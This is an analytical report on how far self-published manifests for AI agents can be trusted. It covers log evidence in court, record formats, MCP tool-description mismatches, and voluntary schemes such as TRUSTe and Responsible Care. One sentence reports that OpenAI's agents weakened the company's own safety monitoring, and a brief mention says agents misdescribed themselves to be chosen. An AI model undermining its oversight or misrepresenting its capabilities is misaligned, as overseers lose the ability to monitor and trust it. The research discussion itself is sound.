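The interruption entry shows that Marlow claimed somebody could halt the agent during a run. It also suggests that Marlow understood the risk, which makes it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the need. But it doesn't show that the button worked or that anyone was watching. A payment after a stop request does not always prove the claim false, because the agent may have sent the instruction before the request and the bank may have executed it afterwards. The log therefore needs to record the time of the instruction as well as the time of the payment.

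A missing stop request is harder to interpret, because nobody may have pressed the button or the system may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that systems may need to write explicit markers when each phase of a task begins and ends. For Marlow, the dashboard could record every press separately from the agent's log.

The logging entry, "basic" with "partial" reconstructability, mainly establishes that Marlow claimed to have a log. This tells the tiler what to ask for and makes it harder for Marlow to deny that a log ever existed. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information once it should have expected a lawsuit. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of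 it. No statutory minimum retention period for high-risk systems would protect this log, so if Marlow routinely deletes entries after a month, the record of 6 October could be gone before the tiler complains.

Nian and colleagues propose a better form of declaration, the Auditability Card. It lists which actions a system records, which phases it covers, which policies someone can check, what chain of responsibility is available, what protects the log, and what happens if the log is missing. In their own answers for Aegis, they acknowledge that it does not cover chains of delegation and cannot recover missing logs. The card is still a self-declaration, but the tiler would learn far more from answers like these than from "basic", and an inspector could test them.

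Marlow's manifest helps least with data handling. Marlow declared that the agent stores no personal data, but the harm on 6 October came from sending data to a stranger, which the field doesn't cover. The declaration was false if the agent took the old invoice it attached from its own memory, but may have been true if it fetched the file from Marlow's mailbox. Only a log that records the source of each attachment would show which happened.

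Marlow needs the same facts for its own breach notification. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to notify the authority, and it must describe the breach. Marlow can't describe it properly without knowing which file the agent sent.

Good evidence conflicts with privacy here, because a log that keeps every attachment also stores the home addresses in them. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as possible solutions but have not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. In this case a hash would probably be enough. The log would keep a hash of the attachment instead of the file, and the tiler could hash the original invoice to check that the two match. Hashing is less safe for short items such as account numbers, since somebody could try every possible number until one produced the right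 hash.

### The manifest in court

Before a court considers what the manifest proves, the tiler has to show that the document is genuine. In a US federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the manifest is what the tiler claims it is. A printout from Marlow's website might meet this test if the person who saved it testifies. A digital signature made with Marlow's key would be stronger evidence. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes, so nobody has to testify about it unless the other side has a real objection.

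It may also be hard to establish which version of the undated manifest applied on 6 October, since Marlow may have edited the file. If it is in Capucci's register, the earlier versions on GitHub help only partly, because their dates come from the developer's computer and the developer can change them. GitHub's server records, or a copy in a web archive, would be better evidence of when the public could read the file. The most reliable solution would be to include the manifest's hash in every entry of the agent's log, which would link each payment to the exact promises in force at the time.

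Hearsay is less of an obstacle for the tiler than for Marlow. US courts generally exclude statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. But under Rule 801(d)(2), a party can use its opponent's own statements, including statements the opponent adopted. The tiler could therefore use the manifest even if the provider wrote it and Marlow only published it. If the tiler offers it only to show that Marlow made a promise, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the tiler isn't asking the court to believe the contents.

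Marlow cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to rely on its own statement. If it offered the manifest to prove that the stop button worked, the tiler could object to it as hearsay, and Marlow would need a witness, a test result or a log instead. The exception for business records probably wouldn't cover a file that Marlow wrote for the public. In a US court, a manifest is therefore much more useful against the company that published it than in its favour. That supports the case for voluntary declaration, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the wording vague.

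Many US courts do not treat purely machine-generated data as hearsay, because no person made a statement, and Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify that a system produces accurate results. Both points apply most easily to log entries such as the time of a payment. A language model's generated explanation for paying an invoice is more doubtful. The log entry may be authentic even if the explanation isn't the real reason, so a court should give it less weight than the record of what the agent did.

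Each EU member state has its own rules of evidence, but the eIDAS Regulation sets common rules for electronic signatures and similar tools. A court may not reject an electronic document merely because it is electronic. The regulation gives more weight to "qualified" tools, which come from providers that national authorities supervise. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Companies can use an electronic seal instead, and if the seal is qualified, courts presume that nobody has altered the data and that they come from the company named.

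A qualified timestamp would be especially useful in the dispute over versions, because a court would presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. Marlow could seal and timestamp every version of the manifest. An ordinary signature or a date on GitHub is still admissible, but the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. The same tools could protect the log, for instance with a qualified timestamp on its latest hash.

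As with any signature, none of these presumptions covers whether the contents are true, so the tiler would still need the log, a witness or a test to prove that the stop button didn't work.

### Shared formats for agent records

A common format would help an investigator combine the records of Marlow, the provider and the bank, and several groups are writing one. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed file with separate entries for messages, tool calls, their results, the model's reasoning and system events. Each entry can include a time, a reference to the previous entry, and whether a person or an AI system contributed it. The paper compares eleven legal and industry frameworks and recommends keeping the records for at least twelve months, which would comfortably cover the tiler's complaint.

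The format also allows extra fields, so Marlow could add the hash of its manifest without waiting for a new version. But a signature alone can't meet one of the draft's goals, which is to assure readers that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. The program that writes the record might leave out the email to the fraudster and then sign the rest.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address this by having every participant keep its own record. The user's system records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and each outside service records what it carried out. A shared identifier travels with the task so an auditor can join the records later. In Marlow's case, the dashboard would record the stop request, the agent would record its payment instruction, and the bank would record the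 transfer. To hide the late payment, someone would have to alter all three records consistently.

The draft gives payments as one example, where ordinary logs tend to record that a payment happened without linking it to an approval. It also keeps the store of records logically separate from the agent, because an operator could deny records made by its own agent, so they would not be enough to prove anything to an outsider. The draft lets each agent run its own store, but this requires more trust in the operator. A small company would probably choose that option because it is cheaper, and the tiler would then lose much of the benefit.

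Other proposals cover parts of the same problem. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) describes a log meant to prevent the audited party from forging its own audit trail, but it records events such as the creation and revocation of an agent's identity rather than payments. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a package of evidence for regulators to inspect. Outside the IETF, the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE in August, an open standard for evidence that secure hardware attests while an agent is running (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). With this many candidates, the bank and the provider could easily choose incompatible formats.

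The IETF has started to discuss whether it should coordinate the work. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an exploratory session in May. The IETF declined on 6 July but held the session in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular drafts and gave the most time, thirty minutes, to an open discussion of scope and a possible charter. Its three use cases covered end users, companies' cloud services, and audio and text, so payments had no separate slot.

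A session of this kind gauges support and cannot adopt a format. The IETF's steering group decides later whether to create a working group, and a finished standard usually takes years after that. For now, investigators can choose among drafts, but the IETF has no agreed format for an agent's records.

Better records also create risks for the people in them. After the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But Flanagan also warned that records of delegation can reveal what a person was trying to achieve, and that shared identifiers may let different services link that person's activities. The tiler might want Marlow to prove where an invoice went without giving every company in the chain a history of the tiler's work. One answer is to use a new identifier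 for each payment and let only an auditor investigating a complaint see the joined records.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

An experiment could test most of the disagreement about manifests as evidence. Nian and colleagues say that a full audit would need a deployed system with known violations, a complete set of evidence and an evaluator. Researchers could run a payment agent in a test company, stage fifty incidents, including false alarms, and then alter some of the ordinary logs. Separate groups of auditors would judge the same incidents. One group would have a manifest and bank statements, a second would also have an ordinary log, a third would also have a signed log, and a fourth would have the signed log but no manifest.

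The researchers already know what happened, so they could count the auditors' correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and cases called undecidable. The most important comparison is between the two groups with signed logs, only one of which also has the manifest. If that group identifies more broken promises or finds the responsible company more often, the manifest adds evidence beyond the logs. If it does no better, the manifest's value lies in publicity and any legal duties attached to it. Repeating the trial with a precise manifest that names account numbers and response times would show how much the result depends on Marlow's vague wording.

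## How accurate self-declared information has been

A supplier who reads a manifest before anything has gone wrong needs to know how often manifests are accurate. Nobody appears to have compared a large set of agent manifests with the agents they describe, partly because so few companies have published one. Researchers have better evidence on the descriptions that come with the tools agents use, which are similar to manifests.

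### Tool descriptions and their code

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. When Marlow's agent needs to make a payment, its language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The model can't see the tool's code, and the protocol doesn't check that the description matches the code.

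Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools' descriptions differ from their code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and excluded 2,170 that had no description, which left 17,030 to check. For each tool, their program gathered its code, the project's own functions that the code calls, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. A language model then compared these with the description.

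Language models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so Shi and colleagues asked the model about each tool twice. One prompt asked whether the description and the code were consistent, and the other asked whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a third prompt asked the model to weigh the two explanations. In a sample that people checked by hand, the first prompt found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were not real. The combined method found 97%, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were real.

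It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the collection and 11.2% of the tools with a description. About 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. In the hand-checked sample, eight of the 200 tools the program had flagged were false alarms, and five of the 200 it had passed were mismatches. But in the full collection the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so the sample understates the share of mismatches it missed. Applying both error rates to the full collection gives roughly 2,200 mismatched tools, or 13% of those with a description. On that estimate, the program found about 83% of the mismatches rather than 97%. These figures are imprecise because the sample contained only five missed cases.

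Shi and colleagues sort mismatches into seven kinds. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Kind | Meaning | Possible example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description promises something the code doesn't do | A payment tool promises to ask for approval and never asks |
| Undeclared function | The code does something extra | An invoice reader also searches the mailbox |
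| Misclaimed function | The code does a different task | A tool for looking up suppliers adds them to the approved list |
| Ambiguous function | The description is too vague to interpret | "Processes invoices" |
| Heavy use of resources | The tool uses far more storage or computing power than a reader would expect | A search tool first copies the whole archive |
| Lasting change | The tool alters files or settings without saying so | Reading an invoice marks it as paid |
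| Data leakage | The tool sends sensitive data elsewhere | A PDF converter uploads each invoice to another company |

The first four kinds, which concern what the tool is for, made up 75.2% of the mismatches, and hidden side effects made up the rest. Overclaiming was the most common kind, at 35.4%. It matters most for a manifest, because a declared safeguard that doesn't exist is an overclaim. One real tool for placing orders on a trading exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

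About 8% of servers had three or more mismatched tools, and these servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. An inspector who finds one false claim from a provider therefore has good reason to check that provider's other claims.

The study probably undercounts vague descriptions, because in a separate test with planted errors, the program caught all 40 overclaims but only 26 of 40 vague descriptions. The description of Marlow's logging as "basic" is similarly vague. The study also has little bearing on claims about people, such as whether a finance manager is available to stop a payment run, because nobody can check those by reading code.

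An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar figure. It analysed 10,240 servers and found that the description and code differed substantially in about 13% of them. However, it counted servers instead of tools and ignored functions that a description promises but the code lacks, so its figure excludes overclaims. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on their own 197 confirmed mismatches, it detected 90. Li and colleagues also found a server whose documentation offered read-only access to GitHub but whose code included a function for changing user information. Severe mismatches were largely absent among the most popular servers. Public scrutiny may explain this, or popular projects may have more careful developers.

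### Self-declared safety hints

MCP also has standard fields that resemble a manifest more closely. Since March 2025, a server can attach four true-or-false "hints" to each tool, indicating whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes could be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. The application that runs the agent can use the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive.

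The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, so applications must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The blog distinguishes a hint, which should still be useful when some servers get it wrong, from a contract, whose value depends on its being true, and argues that contracts belong in the software that enforces them. By that standard, Marlow's manifest consists of hints, although a supplier would naturally read "stoppable mid-execution" as a contract.

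*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official registry that users install on their own machines. Only 195 started and responded. None of their 2,766 tools had a serious error in the schema that defines its inputs, but 58.8% had no safety hints. In a smaller, hand-picked set of servers, the share without hints was 41.5%, so studies of well-known servers give too favourable a picture.

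Even when a tool has hints, they may not reflect anyone's judgement. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet, and 74% of the tools had at least one. But a single publisher produced 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share fell to 53%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as able to do something destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not run the tools, so their census doesn't show how many of the hints were true.

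*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 5.4% of the destructive tools flagged by its search program were declared read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. The share was at least 10.6% when destructive tools the program had missed were included. Compared with Afsar's figure, this suggests that developers omit safety information far more often than they misstate it.

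### Website privacy policies and app labels

Website owners tried something very like a manifest two decades ago. In April 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, issued the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Lorrie Faith Cranor, who helped to specify P3P, explained in a set of slides that a website would encode its privacy policy in a standard machine-readable format. Browser software could then summarise the policy, compare it with the user's preferences and warn of any conflict. A site could also publish a "compact policy", a string of three- and four-character codes summarising its use of cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide whether to accept or block a cookie.

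In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) examined how websites used the codes. They collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and detected errors in 11,176, or about 34%, according to IGERT's summary of the results, *Errors in privacy policies*. Their program looked for invalid codes and for codes that contradicted each other, but it couldn't tell whether a well-formed policy was true. The workshop version, *Token attempt* (McDonald, Leon and colleagues, 2010), acknowledges that confirming this would require first-hand knowledge of each site's practices. The 34% therefore counts only defective statements, and an unknown number of the other policies may have been false.

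IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) reported that faulty P3P codes let cookies through Internet Explorer even when the user's settings should have blocked them. Digital Commerce 360 named Amazon.com among the sites that had used invalid codes. A website could therefore gain from a defective policy, because the browser acted on the codes without checking that they were correct.

P3P never became widely used. Digiday found only rudimentary support in Internet Explorer and Mozilla, and pointed out that websites had little reason to adopt a format that browsers ignored. An honest site gained almost nothing from a careful policy, and a site with a faulty one could still get its cookies accepted. Agent manifests could end up in the same position. Hardly any software reads them now, so a false manifest brings little benefit, but that could change if search services start to rank agents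 by their manifests.

Privacy labels in app stores have had a much larger audience. Apple has required them since the end of 2020, and Google added a similar section to its store in 2022. As with a manifest, the developer supplies the information, in this case by filling in a questionnaire about the data the app collects. The store then shows the answers to users in a standard layout.

Apps are easier for outsiders to check than websites or company agents. A researcher can install an app on a test phone, record what it sends and compare the traffic with the label, without the developer's help. Shi and colleagues based their approach partly on long-running research that compares what Android apps declare with what their code does. But a test phone can't show what a developer does with the data it receives. Marlow's suppliers can check even less than app users can, because they can't install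 the agent.

### What developers disclose about agents

The evidence on agents themselves mostly concerns what developers leave out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. This latest edition covers agents available by 31 December 2025, so some developers may have published more since. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

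| Subject | What the Index found for 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act autonomously document none |
| Monitoring | 10 provide detailed records of actions, six show only summarised reasoning, and 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice at the usage limit |
| Internal safety tests | 25 disclose no results |
| Third-party tests | Three document them, and 23 provide no information |
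| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 document no default practice |

Developers are fairly open about how their agents can be stopped, perhaps because customers ask about stop buttons. But on some platforms where businesses build their own agents, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. If Marlow's provider worked that way, halting one payment run could also halt the agent that answers customers. Marlow's manifest could truthfully say "mid-execution" without revealing this, and the finance manager might hesitate before pressing the button.

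Safety testing is much less well documented. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. For business platforms, the category closest to Marlow's agent, 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in only one. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This is a serious gap because a model's test results don't show whether the agent built on it can exceed a payment limit.

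Some disclosures contain little useful information. HubSpot, which sells business software, states that an outside firm tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but it hasn't published the methods or results, so customers can't tell whether the agents passed.

The Index measures openness rather than accuracy, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. It also covers only large or popular products, and smaller providers may well disclose less. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their figures support this where the problem is missing information. But requiring every field could create a different problem, because a developer who doesn't know the answer may copy one from a template. The Index avoids this by recording "none found" when there is no public information and "none" when a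 feature is confirmed to be absent. A manifest format could likewise accept "not tested" as a valid answer, which would make Marlow's file more accurate.

### Four causes of false declarations

A declaration can be false because of deceit, carelessness, a later change, or ignorance of how the agent behaves. The MCP studies count errors without establishing what the developers intended, so nobody knows how common each cause is. The causes need different remedies, and Marlow's manifest could be false for several reasons at once.

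A manifest might claim that someone can halt the agent during a run when the dashboard can only prevent the next run. If the provider knew this and wrote the claim to win a contract, it was deceit. False declarations can benefit those who make them. Faulty P3P codes let some websites' cookies through, and the AgentHub experiment found agents misdescribing themselves in order to be chosen. But a benefit doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and some of the faulty P3P codes may have been typing errors. The prospect of a penalty is most useful against deceit, though it may also make honest companies take more care.

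The claim that the agent stores no personal data is more likely to be careless, because Capucci's sample file already contains the answer "false". Careless errors tend to repeat. Among MCP servers with several mismatched tools, 66% of the mismatches were of the server's most common kind. Shi and colleagues tentatively attribute this to shared habits and templates. A format's designers could prevent some of these errors by leaving the sample's fields blank and asking developers how they checked each answer.

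Marlow's logging entry was true until the provider switched logging off in the spring. Such changes are common among MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently. Another 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions that applications rely on, so users can't easily look up a tool's earlier definition.

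Descriptions can also go out of date. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. An unchanged description is harmless if the software hasn't changed either, but neither study shows whether the descriptions kept up with the code. An expiry date would help, as would a hash that covered settings such as logging as well as the program.

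A company can also be sincerely wrong about software it didn't write. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol's official software kits for Python and TypeScript, on which many developers build their servers. They confirmed 32 cases in which a kit failed to enforce one of the protocol's rules. For example, one setting must be between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. The same kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the protocol's official test suite. A developer who saw those results could wrongly declare, in good faith, that a server follows the protocol.

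An agent's manifest can also be wrong because the agent behaves in ways that even the company that built it did not expect. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had in some cases weakened the company's own safety monitoring. The threat of punishment does little to prevent such errors in a manifest, since the person who signs it believes it. They can be found only by testing the agent, and by continuing to test it while it is in use.

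### How much a declaration should change a reader's mind

Suppose the tiler reads the declaration "full logging" in an agent's manifest. How much this should raise the tiler's confidence depends on how often manifests for agents without full logs include the same declaration. We can calculate the increase with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability from new evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

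In a hypothetical group of 1,000 payment agents, 600 keep full logs and 400 don't. Ninety percent of the agents that keep full logs declare them, and 30% of the agents that don't keep full logs declare them anyway, for any of the four reasons above.

| | Declares full logging | Doesn't declare it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps full logs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Doesn't keep full logs | 120 | 280 | 400 |
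| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Before reading the manifest, the tiler should put the chance of full logs at 60%. Among the 660 agents that declare full logging, 540 have it, so the chance rises to about 82%:

```
P(full logs | declared) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4)
                        = 0.54 / 0.66
                        ≈ 0.82
```

The declaration is useful evidence, but it leaves almost one chance in five that the log is incomplete. If only 10% of the agents without full logs declared them, the chance that the log is complete would be 93%. If 90% did, perhaps because the format's sample file came with "full" already filled in, the chance would be 60%, the same as before the tiler read the declaration. The companies with full logs behave the same way in all three cases, so the value of their declarations depends on how often companies without full logs make the same claim.

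A missing declaration should also lower the tiler's confidence that an agent has full logging, from 60% to about 18%, because only 60 of the 340 agents that don't declare it have it. This holds only where most companies with good logs declare them. Almost nobody publishes a manifest now, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that an agent's logging is incomplete.

The error rates from the MCP studies can't be used directly in this formula. Shi and colleagues' 9.93% is the share of all tools with any kind of mismatch, but the calculation needs the share of agents lacking a particular safeguard that claim to have it. The two shares can be very different. In the invented example, 120 of the 1,000 agents (12%) falsely claim full logging, but they make up 30% of the agents without full logs, and 18% of the declarations are false.

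An outside test can provide much stronger evidence than the declaration does. In the example, 90% of agents with full logs declare them, compared with 30% of agents without, so a declaration triples the odds of full logging from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. Suppose a tester then plants two invoices and looks for them in the log, and 95% of agents with full logs pass, compared with 5% of those without. A pass multiplies the odds by 19, to about 85 to 1, or a probability of nearly 99%. This assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to whether the company made the declaration. That assumption would fail if a company prepared its logs for inspectors, which is one reason to test without warning.

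### An audit of randomly chosen manifests

An audit could supply the missing numbers. Researchers would draw perhaps 400 manifests at random from a public register and test the agents they describe. Afsar's study is a good model for the sampling because it published the seed for its random draw and recorded an outcome for every server, including those that never started. The register would need to contain many more manifests than anyone has published so far. Paying companies to write manifests for the study would be a poor substitute, since companies that expect an audit will take more care than usual.

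For every manifest, whatever it claimed, testers would run the stop drill, look for planted invoices in the log and search the named systems for personal data. The sample has to include agents that declare weak controls because the formula depends on what companies without a safeguard say about it. If 10% of the claims about stopping were false, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

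Refusals could make the result too imprecise to be useful. Suppose 100 of the 400 companies refused to be tested, and 30 of the other 300 had made a false claim. The share of all 400 that had made a false claim could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if every company that refused was honest, to 32.5%, if none was. A register could reduce refusals by making consent to a random test a condition of listing. Even a complete audit would cover only companies that chose to publish, and those companies may be unusual in the same way as the members of a privacy seal scheme.

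The testers should also record why each false claim was false. The agent's version history would show whether the claim had once been true, and a comparison with the format's sample file would show whether somebody had copied it. Interviews might distinguish ignorance from deceit, though less reliably. Retesting the same agents six months later would show how quickly accurate manifests go out of date.

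Both sides could agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. If nearly all the agents declared to be stoppable during a run can be stopped, and few of the agents that can't be stopped carry that declaration, a tiler would be right to rely on the field. If companies declare a stop button about as often for agents without a working one as for the rest, the field is worthless as evidence, however many companies fill it in. The answer may well differ from field to field.

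## Whether voluntary schemes attract and improve the right firms

Readers of a manifest also need to know what kind of company chooses to publish one. Supporters of voluntary schemes expect careful companies to join and careless ones to improve after joining. Critics expect companies with weak controls to join to improve their reputation and then change nothing. Researchers have tested both predictions in other industries, and schemes that don't check their members have mostly done badly.

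### Signalling and adverse selection

A company with good controls would like to prove that it has them to people who can't see them. Economists call an action that does this a signal. It works only if it burdens a good company less than a bad one, or benefits it more. Marlow could invite its bank to test the stop button without warning, which a company with a broken button would avoid. Copying Capucci's sample file is a poor signal because it takes five minutes whether or not the button works.

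Adverse selection occurs when a scheme mainly attracts the participants its organisers least want. Insurers worry about it because bad drivers want more cover than good ones. A well-known company may see little need for a manifest, whereas an unknown one with weak controls has a lot to gain from looking careful. If readers learn that companies with weak controls publish manifests, they will discount all manifests, and careful companies will have less reason to write them.

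A scheme can also suffer from moral hazard, in which members make less effort because membership protects them from scrutiny. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes another problem, free riding. One company's failure often damages the whole industry's reputation, so each company is tempted to let the others pay for good conduct.

### When a false declaration pays

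A company that cares only about money gains from a false declaration when:

```
benefit > chance of detection × penalty
```

The penalty includes lost customers and damages as well as fines. In this invented example, the provider of Marlow's agent could win contracts worth €40,000 in profit by declaring that customers can halt the agent during a run, when they can only prevent the next one from starting.

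| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the false claim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 5% | €200,000 | €10,000 | Yes |
| Customers run stop drills | 25% | €200,000 | €50,000 | No |
| Nobody checks, but the penalty is higher | 5% | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | No |

More checks and a higher penalty have the same effect in the table, but a small provider may not be able to pay €1 million. If it would go bankrupt after losing €300,000, the expected penalty in the last row is only €15,000, and the false claim is profitable again. A higher chance of detection is therefore likely to deter small providers more than a very large fine.

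The provider could also make the claim true by building a working stop button. If that costs €30,000, the provider gains €10,000, compared with an expected €30,000 from lying when nobody checks. Building becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for lying exceeds €30,000, which at a penalty of €200,000 requires a chance of detection above 15%.

This calculation applies to deceit rather than carelessness, and a broken stop button is more likely to be detected than a hidden copy of an invoice.

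### Privacy seals on websites

Privacy seals, the badges that websites displayed to reassure visitors, provide good evidence on who joins a lightly checked scheme. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on websites' self-assessments and users' complaints. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each website's form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

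Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. It also disputed three of the four sites that Edelman had singled out, saying that two had left the programme and the third was on its customer list by mistake. The privacy objection is partly valid, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or email volume. But if SiteAdvisor rated sites too harshly in general, that would affect sites with and without the seal, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Edelman disclosed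 that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

BBBOnLine, a competing seal, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that strict entry rules select better companies, because the difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with forms or downloads. The scheme also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

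TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the early years and applied recent ones to the old membership lists, so the trend is approximate. Still, a plausible explanation is that respectable founding members gave the seal a good name, and later members benefited from it before the public noticed the difference. A register of agent manifests could develop in the same way, so its first hundred entries might be a misleading guide to the next thousand.

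### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Edelman's figures show which sites had a seal but not whether getting one changed their behaviour. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined both which companies joined Responsible Care, a programme run by the main US chemical trade association, and what happened after they joined. The association started the programme in 1989, after accidents such as the one at Bhopal in India had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, no outsider had to verify the result, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

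It was still reasonable to expect the programme to work. Chief executives could shame their peers in meetings, companies could learn cheaper ways to cut waste, and managers might come to see safety as part of their job. But a company could also use membership to hide poor practice, pointing to the codes after an accident as proof that it had taken care.

King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in its sector, allowing for size. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their sector.

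Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is inconclusive. The study is fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

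After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old rate. This casts doubt on the programme's success. Without that comparison, a trade association could have presented its members' progress as a success, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

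Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that new management systems had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. The findings therefore apply to the programme as it was in the 1990s, when it closely resembled a manifest that nobody checks.

### Programmes with a regulator behind them

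King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body for US nuclear plants. They cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

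This is probably the best case for voluntary schemes, but it is a single industry, and nobody can tell which condition mattered most. Agent providers have none of these advantages to the same degree. There are many of them, they compete for customers, and no authority inspects invoice agents as closely as the commission inspects reactors.

Andrew King describes three features of successful self-regulation programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules. A manifest format could easily provide the forum, but discipline and impartial evaluation would need somebody outside the companies that publish manifests.

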